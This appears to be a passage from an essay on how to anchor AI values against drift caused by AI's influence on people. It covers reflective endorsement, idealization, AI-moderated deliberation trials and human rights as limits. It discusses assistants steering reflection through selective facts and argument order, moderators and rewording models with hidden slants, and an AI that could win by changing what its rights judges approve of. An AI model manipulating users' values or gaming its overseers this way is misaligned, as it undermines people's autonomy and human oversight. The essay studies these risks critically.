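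These replies are strong against global debunking, which targets all our values at once. Dale and Saad call it arguably the least plausible kind, because it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to give up so much of what we believe. Local debunking targets particular values and leaves others to judge them by. To debunk an AI-shaped value locally, one has to show that the influence would have produced it whether or not it was a good value to have. That is probably true of an assistant that flatters everyone into trusting it, but not of one that changed someone's mind about factory farming with evidence they went on to check.

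A coherentist might answer that values don't have to track any independent truth, so an origin unconnected to such truth doesn't undermine them. Street herself favours a view of this kind. Dale and Saad doubt that it avoids the problem. Suppose moral facts are whatever people would settle on after reflection with full information, and someone believes that wasting food is always wrong. If learning where that belief came from would lead them to drop it, its origin counts against it even on this view. Similarly, someone may care about having reached their values through their own thinking. If they learn that they came to like delegating decisions because an app did it by default, that concern gives them a reason to reconsider. A value's history can be one of the background theories in a wide reflective equilibrium, provided somebody has kept a record of it.

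The loop is also more recent than evolution. Evolution influenced human values from the beginning, so Street could plausibly say that people had no values free of its influence with which to examine the rest. An adult who has used an assistant for two years still has many values that it never influenced, and can use them to examine the ones it changed. A child who grows up with an assistant may have far fewer such values.

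## Reflective endorsement as the anchor

One natural proposal is to let people decide which of their values to keep by using some to examine others. On this view, a value counts if the person who holds it approves of it after thinking about it, and an AI should serve the values people would approve of in this way, even when they currently want something else. This is a procedural anchor, meant to block changes that people would reject if they stopped to think.

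### Approving of one's own desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people differ from other animals because they care which of their desires they act on. He compared a drug addict who struggles, always unsuccessfully, against an addiction he hates with one who has no view about whether to want the drug. A system that infers what people want from what they do would treat the two alike. If it also considered what each addict thinks of his own desire, it would have a reason to help the first one quit.

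Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why desires about desires should have this authority, since they are only further desires, and someone could be as indifferent to them as the second addict is to the craving. Appealing to a third level would raise the same question. Frankfurt later replied that a person can end the series by committing to a desire without reservation, much as someone who has checked a sum and sees no reason to doubt the result can reasonably stop checking.

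Watson's own solution is to distinguish what people value from what they merely desire. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet, but he sees nothing good in doing it. He can tell that the urge conflicts with his values because he judges the act bad while wanting to do it. If an AI changes his judgement along with his desire, he has no conflict to notice.

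In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) bases all of morality on endorsement. People can step back from any impulse and ask whether to treat it as a reason to act. On Korsgaard's account, the impulse gives them a reason only if they can endorse it on reflection, and their endorsement doesn't have to match an independent moral fact. What they can endorse depends on how they see themselves. A doctor who feels like gossiping about a patient, for example, may be unable to endorse the impulse because they see themselves as a doctor.

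In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Nagel (1996) asks why the reflecting self has to decide anything instead of just watching, why it has to decide by general reasons, and how it works out what those reasons are. The last question matters most for an anchor. G. A. Cohen gave the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of honour and would, on reflection, endorse killing someone when the code requires it. Korsgaard replied that valuing anything commits us to valuing humanity, in other people as well as ourselves, so the Mafioso has a deeper obligation to give up the code. If her argument works, reflective endorsement includes a minimum moral standard. Many critics think it fails, in which case an AI anchored to endorsement should help the Mafioso.

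### What people would want if they knew more

People often reflect badly, or not at all. Idealizing subjectivism therefore holds that something is valuable for a person because an idealized version of that person would value it. The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) argues that we need this idealization because if whatever you approve of were automatically right for you, you could never be mistaken and would have no reason to reflect.

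The best-known version for AI is Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, written for a future AI powerful enough to decide what happens to humanity. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. It is in box B. An AI that hands him box A has followed his decision, but it hasn't given him what he wanted. Yudkowsky's AI would model what people would want under several changes:

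| Change to the modelled person | Example or reason |
|---|---|
| Knows more | Fred learns which box holds the diamond |
| Thinks faster or better | Someone with a complicated plan for reaching a banana finds a simple one after another week's thought |
| Is more the person they wish they were | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it |
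| Has grown up further alongside others | People develop their values together, so a model of someone thinking alone would leave out much of what makes them kinder |
| Counts only the desires they want to count | The AI asks whether Fred wants a given desire included at all |

The AI should trust the result less as the modelled person gets further from the real one, a gap Yudkowsky calls distance. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree with the conclusion once someone explained it. At a medium distance, he would need a long education first, and at a long distance, he would find the conclusion incomprehensible. The AI also has to allow for predictions that come out differently each time and for people who contradict themselves.

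When people disagree, the strength and clarity of their preferences count as well as the number who hold them, so a weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky's example is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should stop and call a programmer or shut down safely.

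Yudkowsky had second thoughts about these rules while writing the essay. Requiring a compromise for every change makes the programmers' mistakes hard to undo, so the rules might suit a society better than they suit the first step toward one. The procedure is meant to be only that first step. Its main purpose is to determine what humanity would want to replace it with, which could be a constitution or no AI at all.

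Reflective endorsement can revise itself, so as an anchor it is open to the sceptic's charge of circularity. Yudkowsky grants that different starting procedures might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard, and is content with that as long as the result is a nice place to live. But deciding whether a place is nice takes a standard that doesn't come from the procedure.

One safeguard would be a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only accept or reject it. Yudkowsky worries that this gives people in the past a veto over the future. An American in 1800 might well have rejected the America of 2000, since even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

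The proposal doesn't place people's idealized wishes outside the AI either. In a 2004 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky explains that the process that works out humanity's volition would also decide what the AI's own code should be, so the AI isn't independent of the volition it tries to satisfy. The loop also appears in the essay, where the procedure looks ahead to what people will later value, although its own output is one of the main things that will shape those values. Yudkowsky was still looking for a way to stop this becoming an infinite recursion.

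### Why idealize, and which way

David Enoch objected in 2005 that subjectivists have no good reason to idealize people's attitudes. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) explains the argument with the example of a watch. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were always whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Similarly, if people's attitudes create value, there seems to be no reason to improve the attitudes first. Subjectivists could stick to actual desires, but then they have to say that marrying your high-school sweetheart would be good for you because you desperately want to, even if the two of you are incompatible.

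Sobel answers that idealization gives people a more accurate understanding of their options. In a careful test of your favourite ice cream, you would clean your palate between flavours and vary the order in which you try them. The test might even be double-blind, so that nobody could steer your answer. None of this assumes that there is a best flavour for you apart from what you like. Enoch wasn't persuaded. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, he repeats the complaint that these theories base value on people's responses and then count only some of them.

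I think Sobel is right about ice cream, and the same answer applies to Fred's boxes. But it gives less support to modelling Fred as the person he wishes he were, because that changes Fred himself as well as what he knows.

It is often hard to separate insight from brainwashing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who finds idealizing subjectivism attractive, imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who has read everything will have read this novel too. The altruist might call the change brainwashing before reading it but would call it insight afterwards, and the theory needs a way to determine which judgment is right.

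If people may choose how to idealize themselves, their choice is beyond criticism, even if it is confused or short-sighted. Requiring instead that their idealized selves would choose the same method is circular, and the requirement is far too easy to satisfy. Carlsmith points out that someone who brainwashed you into caring only about paperclips could also make you regard the brainwashing as the moment you realized the truth.

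Carlsmith also doubts that idealization yields a single answer. You might end up with different values depending on which books you read first, and knowing every fact wouldn't tell you how to settle a conflict between loyalty and fairness. Finally, the theory makes people oddly passive. They try to find out what an idealized self would choose, but that self has nobody better to consult and has to make up its own mind.

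A subjectivist can tolerate much of this. Very few of the people you might become after careful reflection would want to torture cats, so idealization can rule that out even if it can't tell you which career to pursue. This fits Yudkowsky's idea that stopping something should require less agreement than doing it. As for passivity, Carlsmith suggests treating idealized selves as advisers you are free to ignore. This seems a sensible way to live, but it is a weaker anchor because you then rely on your present judgement, which the AI may already have influenced.

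### When AI supplies the reflection

Suppose someone has looked after their father at home for years and wonders whether they still believe that children owe their parents this. They talk it over with an assistant. It tells them how many old people have falls at home, but not how many are unhappy after moving into care. It makes a strong case for independence and a weak one for duty. It asks what they would do with their evenings rather than how their father would describe the past few years. The assistant can do all this without lying, and the person may think carefully before deciding that their old belief was a mistake.

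Even a carefully balanced assistant has to present arguments in some order. In a simple model, 0 is the belief that children owe their parents care at home, and 1 is the belief that they owe them nothing special. A person starts at 0 and hears three arguments, for positions 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They dismiss any argument for a position more than 0.5 away from their own, and otherwise move halfway toward that position.

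| Order in which they hear the arguments | Where they end up |
|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Any other order | 0.2 |

If the mildest argument comes first, each one makes the next seem reasonable, but if the most radical comes first, it sounds absurd, and so does the next. Repeating the list in the same order until the person's end point stops changing shrinks the gap between the two orders from 0.4 to less than 0.2. The person then finishes at 0.69 when the order runs from mild to radical and at 0.51 when it runs the other way, so the assistant still has some control over the result.

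The person would endorse any of these end points. The dependence is even greater in Yudkowsky's proposal, because the AI predicts all of the reflection and nobody actually does it.

### Endorsement after manipulation

Philosophers of autonomy have long used manipulation cases to test endorsement. In Alfred Mele's 1995 case, Ann is a philosopher who works all day because she values the work, and she came to value it through her own choices. Beth is equally talented but cares about other things and works less. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who give Ann's values to Beth overnight. Beth wakes up, thinks about her new values and wholeheartedly approves of them.

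Frankfurt's test doesn't distinguish between the two women. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess and control what she values. Frankfurt accepted the opposite conclusion, holding that if people fully identify with their desires, it doesn't matter how they came to have them. His position provides almost no anchor against drift, because it allows any change in people's values that also leads them to endorse the new values.

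John Christman proposed in 1991 that endorsement should also cover a value's history. Roughly, a desire is your own if you didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted had you paid attention to it. If we told Beth about the brainwashers, she might be grateful rather than appalled, because she now loves hard work. Christman therefore also requires that nothing has impaired the person's ability to reflect on the process. This is the right requirement, but it means someone has to tell sound reflection from impaired reflection before using reflection as a test.

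Mele's case is also easier to judge than the ones an assistant is likely to produce. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's judgement, whereas the assistant in the previous example used facts and questions to engage the person's judgement. Parents and teachers do the same, so a condition on history has to separate acceptable influences from unacceptable ones, rather than rule out every influence a person hasn't examined. Some proposed rules for legitimate change would make endorsement a formal constraint in an AI's design, and they need the same distinction.

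### Protecting and checking reflection

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposes separating reflection from competition. AI systems would earn money for people, defend them and compete on their behalf while people worked out what they wanted at their own pace. People would later tell the systems how to use any resources gained. The competition could continue as long as it didn't affect the conclusions people reached. Christiano thinks this may be more realistic than pausing competition, which would mean halting even economic development that gave someone an advantage.

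Persuasion is hard to fit into this scheme. Talking to other people is part of thinking well, but it also lets them manipulate you. Groups could reflect separately for a long time, but then they wouldn't learn from one another. Christiano also worries that competition keeps people sane, because communities with very bad habits of thought now tend to lose out to others. The computer engineer Wei Dai is more pessimistic, and suspects that without competition habits of thought would drift like fashions in clothing. Dai guesses that bad deliberation could easily reduce the future's potential value by more than half, while Christiano puts the loss at around 20 per cent. They disagree mainly about whether people eventually abandon bad ideas, and neither has much evidence.

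Even a perfect shield would keep out only other people's AI systems. Someone who reflects behind it with their own assistant is still in the loop in which humans and AI shape each other's values.

Another remedy is to change how the assistant behaves. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, considers a personal adviser that keeps one model of who you are and another of who you want to be, and tries to bring the first closer to the second. Suppose it thinks you want to be a vegetarian. A host offers you meat, the adviser reminds you of your aim, and you reply that you no longer care about it. The adviser may have misunderstood you, you may have changed your mind, or you may be making excuses. If the adviser always accepts what you say, it indulges your excuses, but if it never does, it holds you to values you have outgrown. Lang calls this dilemma the Anchoring Problem.

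Lang's solution is for the adviser to reason with you. It asks whether you ever held the value, what you felt when it reminded you of that value, and what has changed. It requires more explanation for a change that is sudden, large and poorly motivated, and it doesn't change its models if the answer remains unclear. You only have to show that you really hold the new value, not defend it.

This would probably catch many excuses, but it isn't designed to catch drift. If the adviser has changed your values, you really do hold the new ones. If the change came in a hundred small steps over several years, no single step was sudden or large enough to be questioned much. The adviser would do better if it also compared your values with those you held years ago and showed you which suggestions it made in between.

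Other authors have proposed a "Socratic" AI that helps people reason but has no values of its own. Lang doubts this is possible, because something has to determine which questions it asks. Lang also concludes that users can't be free to rewrite the rules by which their adviser accepts changes, because the adviser would then lose the authority it used to approve the rewrite. So developers have to set those rules, and the sceptic can reasonably call them a fixed target at a higher level.

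Lang recognises that people may also believe an adviser's false claims about them because it seems to know them well, and then gradually change to fit the description. Lang answers that advertisers and social media already influence people with less consent, and that many separate personal advisers are less dangerous than one central system. The second point is much weaker if most of the advisers run on the same few models.

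People could also check their conclusions by reflecting with a different AI, or with none. Models trained on similar data may share the same slant, so their agreement can be weak evidence. A person also can't reflect twice from the same starting point, because they remember the first attempt. Comparing separate groups avoids the memory problem. Suppose 300 people are randomly assigned to consider the question about caring for parents with one assistant, with another assistant or with no AI. In the first group, 60 per cent give up the belief that children owe their parents care at home, compared with 58 per cent in the second and 35 per cent in the third.

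The two assistants may share a bias, or they may both have told people something important that the third group never learned. A fourth group could read the same facts on paper. If about 58 per cent of them also gave up the belief, the facts would explain most of the gap. If only 37 per cent did, the cause would more likely be the arguments, the questions or the order. The people running the comparison would still have to decide whether the assistants' questions had helped people think or led them to an answer.

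## Public deliberation run with AI as the anchor

People can also examine their values together, so that others notice what one person, or that person's assistant, has left out. Deliberative democracy is based on this idea. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* describes it as a theory that a community must ground its decisions in public argument among free and equal citizens. Participants are expected to give reasons that make sense to people in other positions, unlike in an ordinary vote, which counts whatever preferences people have on the day. A homeowner who opposes new flats because they would lower the value of his house has to find a reason a tenant could accept, or admit that he has none.

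The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the theory its best-known form, in which people should accept a claim only if they are free to question it and ask for reasons. *Deliberation as a condition for meaningful participation in health and healthcare research* concludes from this that participants must also be free to question how the organizers framed the problem. If deliberation served as a procedural anchor for AI, developers would update a system's target only when a deliberating public approved the change.

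Deliberation is slow. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) how American patients, doctors and advocates worked out fairer rules for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and patients praised the result, but reaching it took 20 years. The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma between equality, mass participation and thoughtful discussion. A national vote gives up the discussion, an online forum lets organized groups dominate, and a citizens' assembly has room for only a few hundred people.

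AI might ease the trilemma by moderating many small groups at once, translating between them and summarizing what thousands of people said. Software already helps moderate discussions on a Stanford platform, which had hosted over 30,000 people by December 2025, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026).

### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the best-known AI mediator, which they built at Google DeepMind and named the Habermas Machine. A round takes about 15 minutes:

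1. Each of about five people privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, judging from what that member wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and keeps the top statements.
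5. The members rank these themselves, and the winner goes back to the group.
6. Each member privately writes a critique. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions and critiques, and selects among them as before.
7. The members rank the revised statements and say whether they prefer the new winner or the old one.

The simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed. Suppose there are three candidates: lowering the voting age for all elections (A), lowering it for local elections only (B), and leaving it unchanged (C).

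| Members | Predicted ranking if the model reads everyone correctly | Predicted ranking if it misreads one person |
|---|---|---|
| Two | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| One | B, A, C | A, B, C |
| Two | C, B, A | C, B, A |
| Winner | B, by 3 to 2 over each rival | A, by 3 to 2 over each rival |

In the first case, the compromise wins although only one person likes it best. In the second, a single wrong prediction makes A win. The members can correct this when they vote themselves, but only if B is still among the statements they see.

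### What the trials found

In all, 5,734 British adults took part. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each to mediate, giving them some training and offering a bonus for popular statements. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The margin is modest, and the human mediators were amateurs who had no chance to revise their statements after criticism. The machine's statements were also longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

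Opinions also converged. Agreement, measured as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue, rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement didn't rise among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions, so exposure to other views alone doesn't explain the increase. The mediator may not have needed to be an AI, however, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

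The minority made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement, in line with its share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised one. But the majority still grew more often than the minority, in about 30 per cent of rounds compared with 20 to 26 per cent.

The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, and support for encouraging national pride from 42 to 57 per cent. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. Every group in the assembly used the machine, so nobody knows what the same people would have concluded without it.

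This kind of research needs a comparison group, because people's answers change a great deal even without deliberation. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) compares people who deliberated at a forum in 2022 with a control group who only answered the survey twice. The typical correlation between first and second answers was 0.25 for those who deliberated and 0.30 for those who didn't. Deliberation reshuffled opinions a little more, but most of the reshuffling happened without it.

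Later trials suggest that AI moderators help groups share what their members know. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 56.5 per cent of groups with an AI moderator picked the right candidate, against 32.6 per cent of groups on their own. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an AI moderator drew out and summarized information better than a human one, although groups still struggled to combine what they had heard. Both trials used tasks with a correct answer. The same method can't show whether a moderator leads people to better values, because a question such as what children owe their parents has no agreed answer to check against.

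### Measuring the moderator's own slant

Tessler and colleagues checked whether their machine had a slant. For each discussion in the assembly, they measured how many of the machine's statements fell on the "agree" side of the group's middle opinion, then tested whether groups that saw more of these statements moved further toward agreeing. They found no significant link. But the estimate was positive, and its margin of error ran from slightly below zero to about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so they could have missed a moderate effect. The test also couldn't detect a slant that was equally strong in every group, because it relied on differences between groups.

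Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, measured an AI moderator's influence more directly, by comparing discussions with and without one. In their second study, 225 groups of three spent five minutes at a time discussing how to divide real money between charities. With a moderator instructed to step in when a discussion went wrong, people gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than they did without a moderator. With one instructed to summarize, they gave it 3.8 points less. Some other charities gained. Agreement within groups didn't change significantly, so measuring agreement alone would have missed these shifts.

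This part of the study was exploratory. With nine charities and two moderators, some differences would appear by chance, but this one is probably too large for that. The transcripts suggest that it arose because the moderators kept repeating the splits that members had proposed, including unusual ones, which made outliers look like serious options. The difference doesn't show that the model was biased against women's charities.

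Participants still liked the moderators. Many said the AI made the discussion more inclusive, although it didn't make speaking turns more equal. So people's feeling that they got a fair hearing is weak evidence that they did. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg had raised a similar worry about the Habermas Machine. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that people may trust it because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method. Parisi and colleagues didn't compare the AI with human moderators, who might steer a group just as much.

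An AI with a smaller role may have less influence. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in each political conversation an assistant that suggested better ways to phrase their messages. The person could accept, edit or ignore the suggestions. The conversations improved, and participants' policy positions did not measurably shift.

### Collective Constitutional AI and what followed

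In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public participation in technology, asked about a thousand Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own, and contributed 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. They didn't discuss anything with one another, so the process was closer to a survey that respondents help write than to deliberation in Habermas's sense.

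The organizers removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. Polis had sorted the voters into two groups by their opinions. For each statement, the organizers multiplied the estimated chance that a member of one group would agree by the same figure for the other group, and kept statements scoring above about 0.72. This rule makes it hard for either group to outvote the other. If everyone in one group but only 70 per cent of the other agrees with a statement, it scores 0.70 and is dropped.

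The organizers turned the surviving statements into 75 principles. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* compares these with the company's own 58, and about half of the ideas overlap. The public's list puts more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. It also includes principles favoring responses that are least likely to control or lead humans, and that encourage users to consult other sources. A model that followed principles like these would slow the loop.

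Huang and colleagues trained one model on each list. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias than the other on all nine dimensions they tested, and was about as capable. But they had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles, and they left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve.

The company's own document also shaped the public one. It inspired seven of the 21 example statements that the first voters saw, and the organizers set the cut-off so that the public list would contain as many ideas as the company's. They had practical reasons, and they doubt that the examples changed much, since participants added hundreds of statements. Still, a different cut-off would have produced a different constitution from the same votes.

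OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to design other procedures for public input. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed them and found that the teams shared several assumptions they rarely stated. In more recent designs, AI takes part on people's behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that a faster mediator doesn't save participants time, since they still have to read, write and come back, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) proposes an experiment comparing three processes: an agent interviews a person and then speaks for them, a single AI interviews them and writes the policy alone, or the person joins the discussion directly. Even in the third process, the other four speakers are AI agents playing characters, so no group in the experiment is all human.

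Representatives of this kind might predict what people would say, but the people themselves don't have to answer one another's reasons, which is what is supposed to give a value authority when it comes out of deliberation.

### The opinions people bring with them

Agreement is good evidence only when its sources are independent, as the formal work on witnesses showed. AI can influence a deliberation at three points. The first is before the deliberation begins, because participants arrive with opinions that AI may already have influenced.

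The usual safeguard is to choose participants at random. This stops an organized group from filling the assembly with its members, but it doesn't correct for an influence that has reached the whole population. Suppose years of AI use have raised the share of people who are happy to leave major decisions to software from 30 to 60 per cent. A random sample of 200 people will contain about 120 of them, so the assembly will start from the drifted position.

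Random selection also works only if the people selected agree to come. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation when AI would run it, and sceptics of AI were the most reluctant. An AI-run assembly may therefore lose the members best placed to notice AI's influence. The experiment with Anthropic's chatbot screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilots without the screen had produced poor data. That was reasonable if the aim was usable rules, but it is counterproductive for an anchor because it excludes the people least affected by the loop between humans and AI.

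Discussion might correct some of these opinions if participants learned something new. Citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts for this reason. The Habermas Machine leaves that step out. As *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes, it only looks for common ground among people who are already informed.

### The choice of questions and words

AI can also influence what people discuss and how they express it. In the Habermas Machine trials, a language model drafted the questions from a few examples, and the researchers removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández objects that this lets the AI set the political agenda.

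The designers had also settled the purpose of the discussion in advance. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* points out that they built the machine to produce agreement and then counted agreement as success. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes the philosopher Alessandro Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation organized around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of where they stand. That is a good answer if the system rewards such statements, but it rewards whatever the members are likely to rank highly, which may be a fair account of a dispute or a bland sentence that offends nobody.

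An AI moderator's wording is harder to check than the agenda. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to improve people's posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. The models still tended to shift the posts, for example toward gun control and against atheism. Yet the same models expressed favourable opinions of atheism when asked directly, so an organizer can't reliably find a moderator's slant by asking for its views.

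The paper also models how small shifts build up when people exchange messages through an AI. Suppose a group's opinion starts at 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the AI's rewording moves every message a tenth of the way toward 0.80. The first rewording moves a message from 0.40 to 0.44. If people base a fifth of their next opinion on their original one and the rest on the messages they read, the group reaches 0.47 after three exchanges and eventually settles at 0.51, nearly three times as far from its start as one rewording would move it.

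One safeguard is to have groups deliberate with different, unrelated models and compare their conclusions, but this can expose only the slants the models don't share. Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar slants in models from five families, and *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites studies that place most leading models left of centre, with mixed evidence on Grok.

Giving some groups a human moderator is a better check, because a human's slant is less likely to match the AI's, but it takes many people. Suppose 60 per cent of participants in AI-moderated groups end up supporting a proposal, against 55 per cent in human-moderated groups. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the organizers would need about 1,500 people with each kind of moderator, and more because members of a group influence one another. An assembly of 200 would almost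 certainly miss the difference. Organizers could instead test a moderator in large trials beforehand, although its slant may differ from topic to topic.

### The reading of the result

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarize public opinion for large deliberations. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. Every model's summaries represented the self-described minority less well than the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 on a question about tariffs and about 0.02 on one about how AI changes people's lives. When the researchers split the opinions at random instead, the gap nearly vanished.

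These gaps are small but consistent, and a reader would struggle to spot them. The researchers scored the summaries with another trained model, which matched human ratings only moderately well. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that partisan bias in AI summaries of parliamentary debates came mainly from leaving speakers out. Someone has to go back to the debate to find an omission, whereas a politician can complain about a misquotation after reading only the summary.

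Publishing the transcripts lets people check the AI's statements against what participants wrote, but almost nobody will read thousands of contributions, and those who want to check will probably ask an AI. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest working in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the system would write a statement for each table, then combine those statements ten at a time. Ten people can easily tell whether a statement reflects what they wrote. The later stages are harder to check, because people at a table can see that their point has disappeared but not whether the other tables outweighed it or the model dropped it. Human readers could take a random sample of tables and write their own summaries for comparison.

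### Whether deliberation is open to capture

Critics found problems with public deliberation long before anyone proposed AI moderators. People with more time, money or confidence tend to dominate discussions, and some speakers exaggerate their views to pull the result their way. Whoever convenes an assembly chooses the question and the experts, and can present the outcome as the will of the people. Adding AI gives the company that develops it an interest in the process too. Palomo Hernández suspects that a tool like the Habermas Machine is also publicity for Google, since people who see AI helping democracy may demand less regulation of AI.

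Deliberative democrats answer that these are failures to deliberate properly, and that their theory explains what went wrong in each case: somebody with a stake had no say, or nobody could challenge the framing. They have also developed remedies, such as selection by lot and balanced briefing papers. No alternative is free of the problem, since money and organization influence elections too.

This reply is strong when the capture serves a particular interest. If a property company packs a planning meeting, the tenants have good reason to object, and they know which arguments were missing. Drift may have no such opponents. If AI has moved almost everyone in the same direction, participants can speak freely and answer every objection raised without anyone thinking of the one that matters. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports a small-scale warning sign. When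 AI agents joined human groups as ordinary members, some mixtures produced strong agreement on ideas that were more abstract and less grounded in human experience. These were also the mixtures in which people resisted the agents' contributions least.

Palomo Hernández wants the design of such tools to be decided democratically. Using human moderators for that decision is a fairly easy way to avoid a regress in which each AI moderator's design is settled in a discussion run by another. A few hundred people can meet face to face to choose an AI moderator's instructions and voting rule, and it doesn't matter much if they take a year. They would still bring their own opinions, including any that AI had already changed.

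## Human rights as a fixed floor

If the values of an assembly's members may already have drifted, one response is to set a substantive floor, which keeps some questions off their agenda and leaves the rest open. Human rights are the obvious candidate. Governments wrote the main texts between 1948 and 1966, without any influence from chatbots, and more than 170 states have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

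### Rights as limits on what an AI may do

Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, separate an AI's goal from the limits within which it pursues that goal. A household robot whose goal is a clean house, for example, could keep it clean by stopping anyone from entering. Bajgar and Horenovsky propose negative rights as the limits. These rights protect people from interference, and include the rights to life and property and the right not to be tortured. They leave positive rights, which entitle people to things such as schooling or a pension, mainly to governments, because it makes little sense to require every AI system to provide pensions.

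A list of rights settles few cases by itself, so one proposal counts an AI's behaviour as respecting human rights if judges in a particular system of adjudication would decide that it does. The judges would ask which rights the behaviour affects, whether it interferes with them, and whether the interference has a lawful justification. The AI would learn to predict their answers, partly from past cases, and drop plans they would probably condemn.

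The AI also loses points for risking a violation. Suppose it can earn at most 100 points from its task, and people will tolerate at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a violation. The penalty should be 100 divided by 1/1,000, or 100,000 points. A plan with a 1 in 500 chance of a violation would then lose the AI 200 points on average, more than it could earn from the task. The paper describes the divisor as the probability with which the system should respect the right, but the formula works only if the divisor is the tolerated chance of a violation. If the task has no maximum score, no penalty is certain to be large enough.

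If judges' rulings define rights, an AI that does well whenever judges approve has an incentive to change what they approve of. Bajgar and Horenovsky consider this one of the main open challenges for their proposal. As a remedy, the system could sometimes describe a plan without carrying it out, so that later judges could assess it without having experienced its effects. Judges could also reopen old rulings once they had better tools and could see the long-term consequences.

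Both ideas would help against deception but would do less against drift. Withholding one plan doesn't undo the influence of all the other AI the judges have used. Later judges would know more about the consequences, but humans and AI would also have had longer to shape each other's values.

### Agreement without shared reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that an AI should follow principles that people with different outlooks can accept. Even if somebody discovered the true morality, they couldn't convince everyone by evidence and argument, and building it into a powerful AI anyway would let some people dominate others. Gabriel looks for what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. Some support human rights because they hold life sacred, others because they see rights as a contract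 between citizen and state, and others because rights have a good record of preventing harm. Gabriel cites justifications for human rights from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Bajgar and Horenovsky add that even authoritarian governments don't want AI systems violating rights on their own initiative.

Agreement among moral traditions is better evidence than agreement between people and the AI assistants they consult. Traditions that condemned murder and theft long before they had much contact with each other reached those views more independently. They aren't fully independent, since diplomats negotiated the modern human rights texts together, but their values didn't come from language models.

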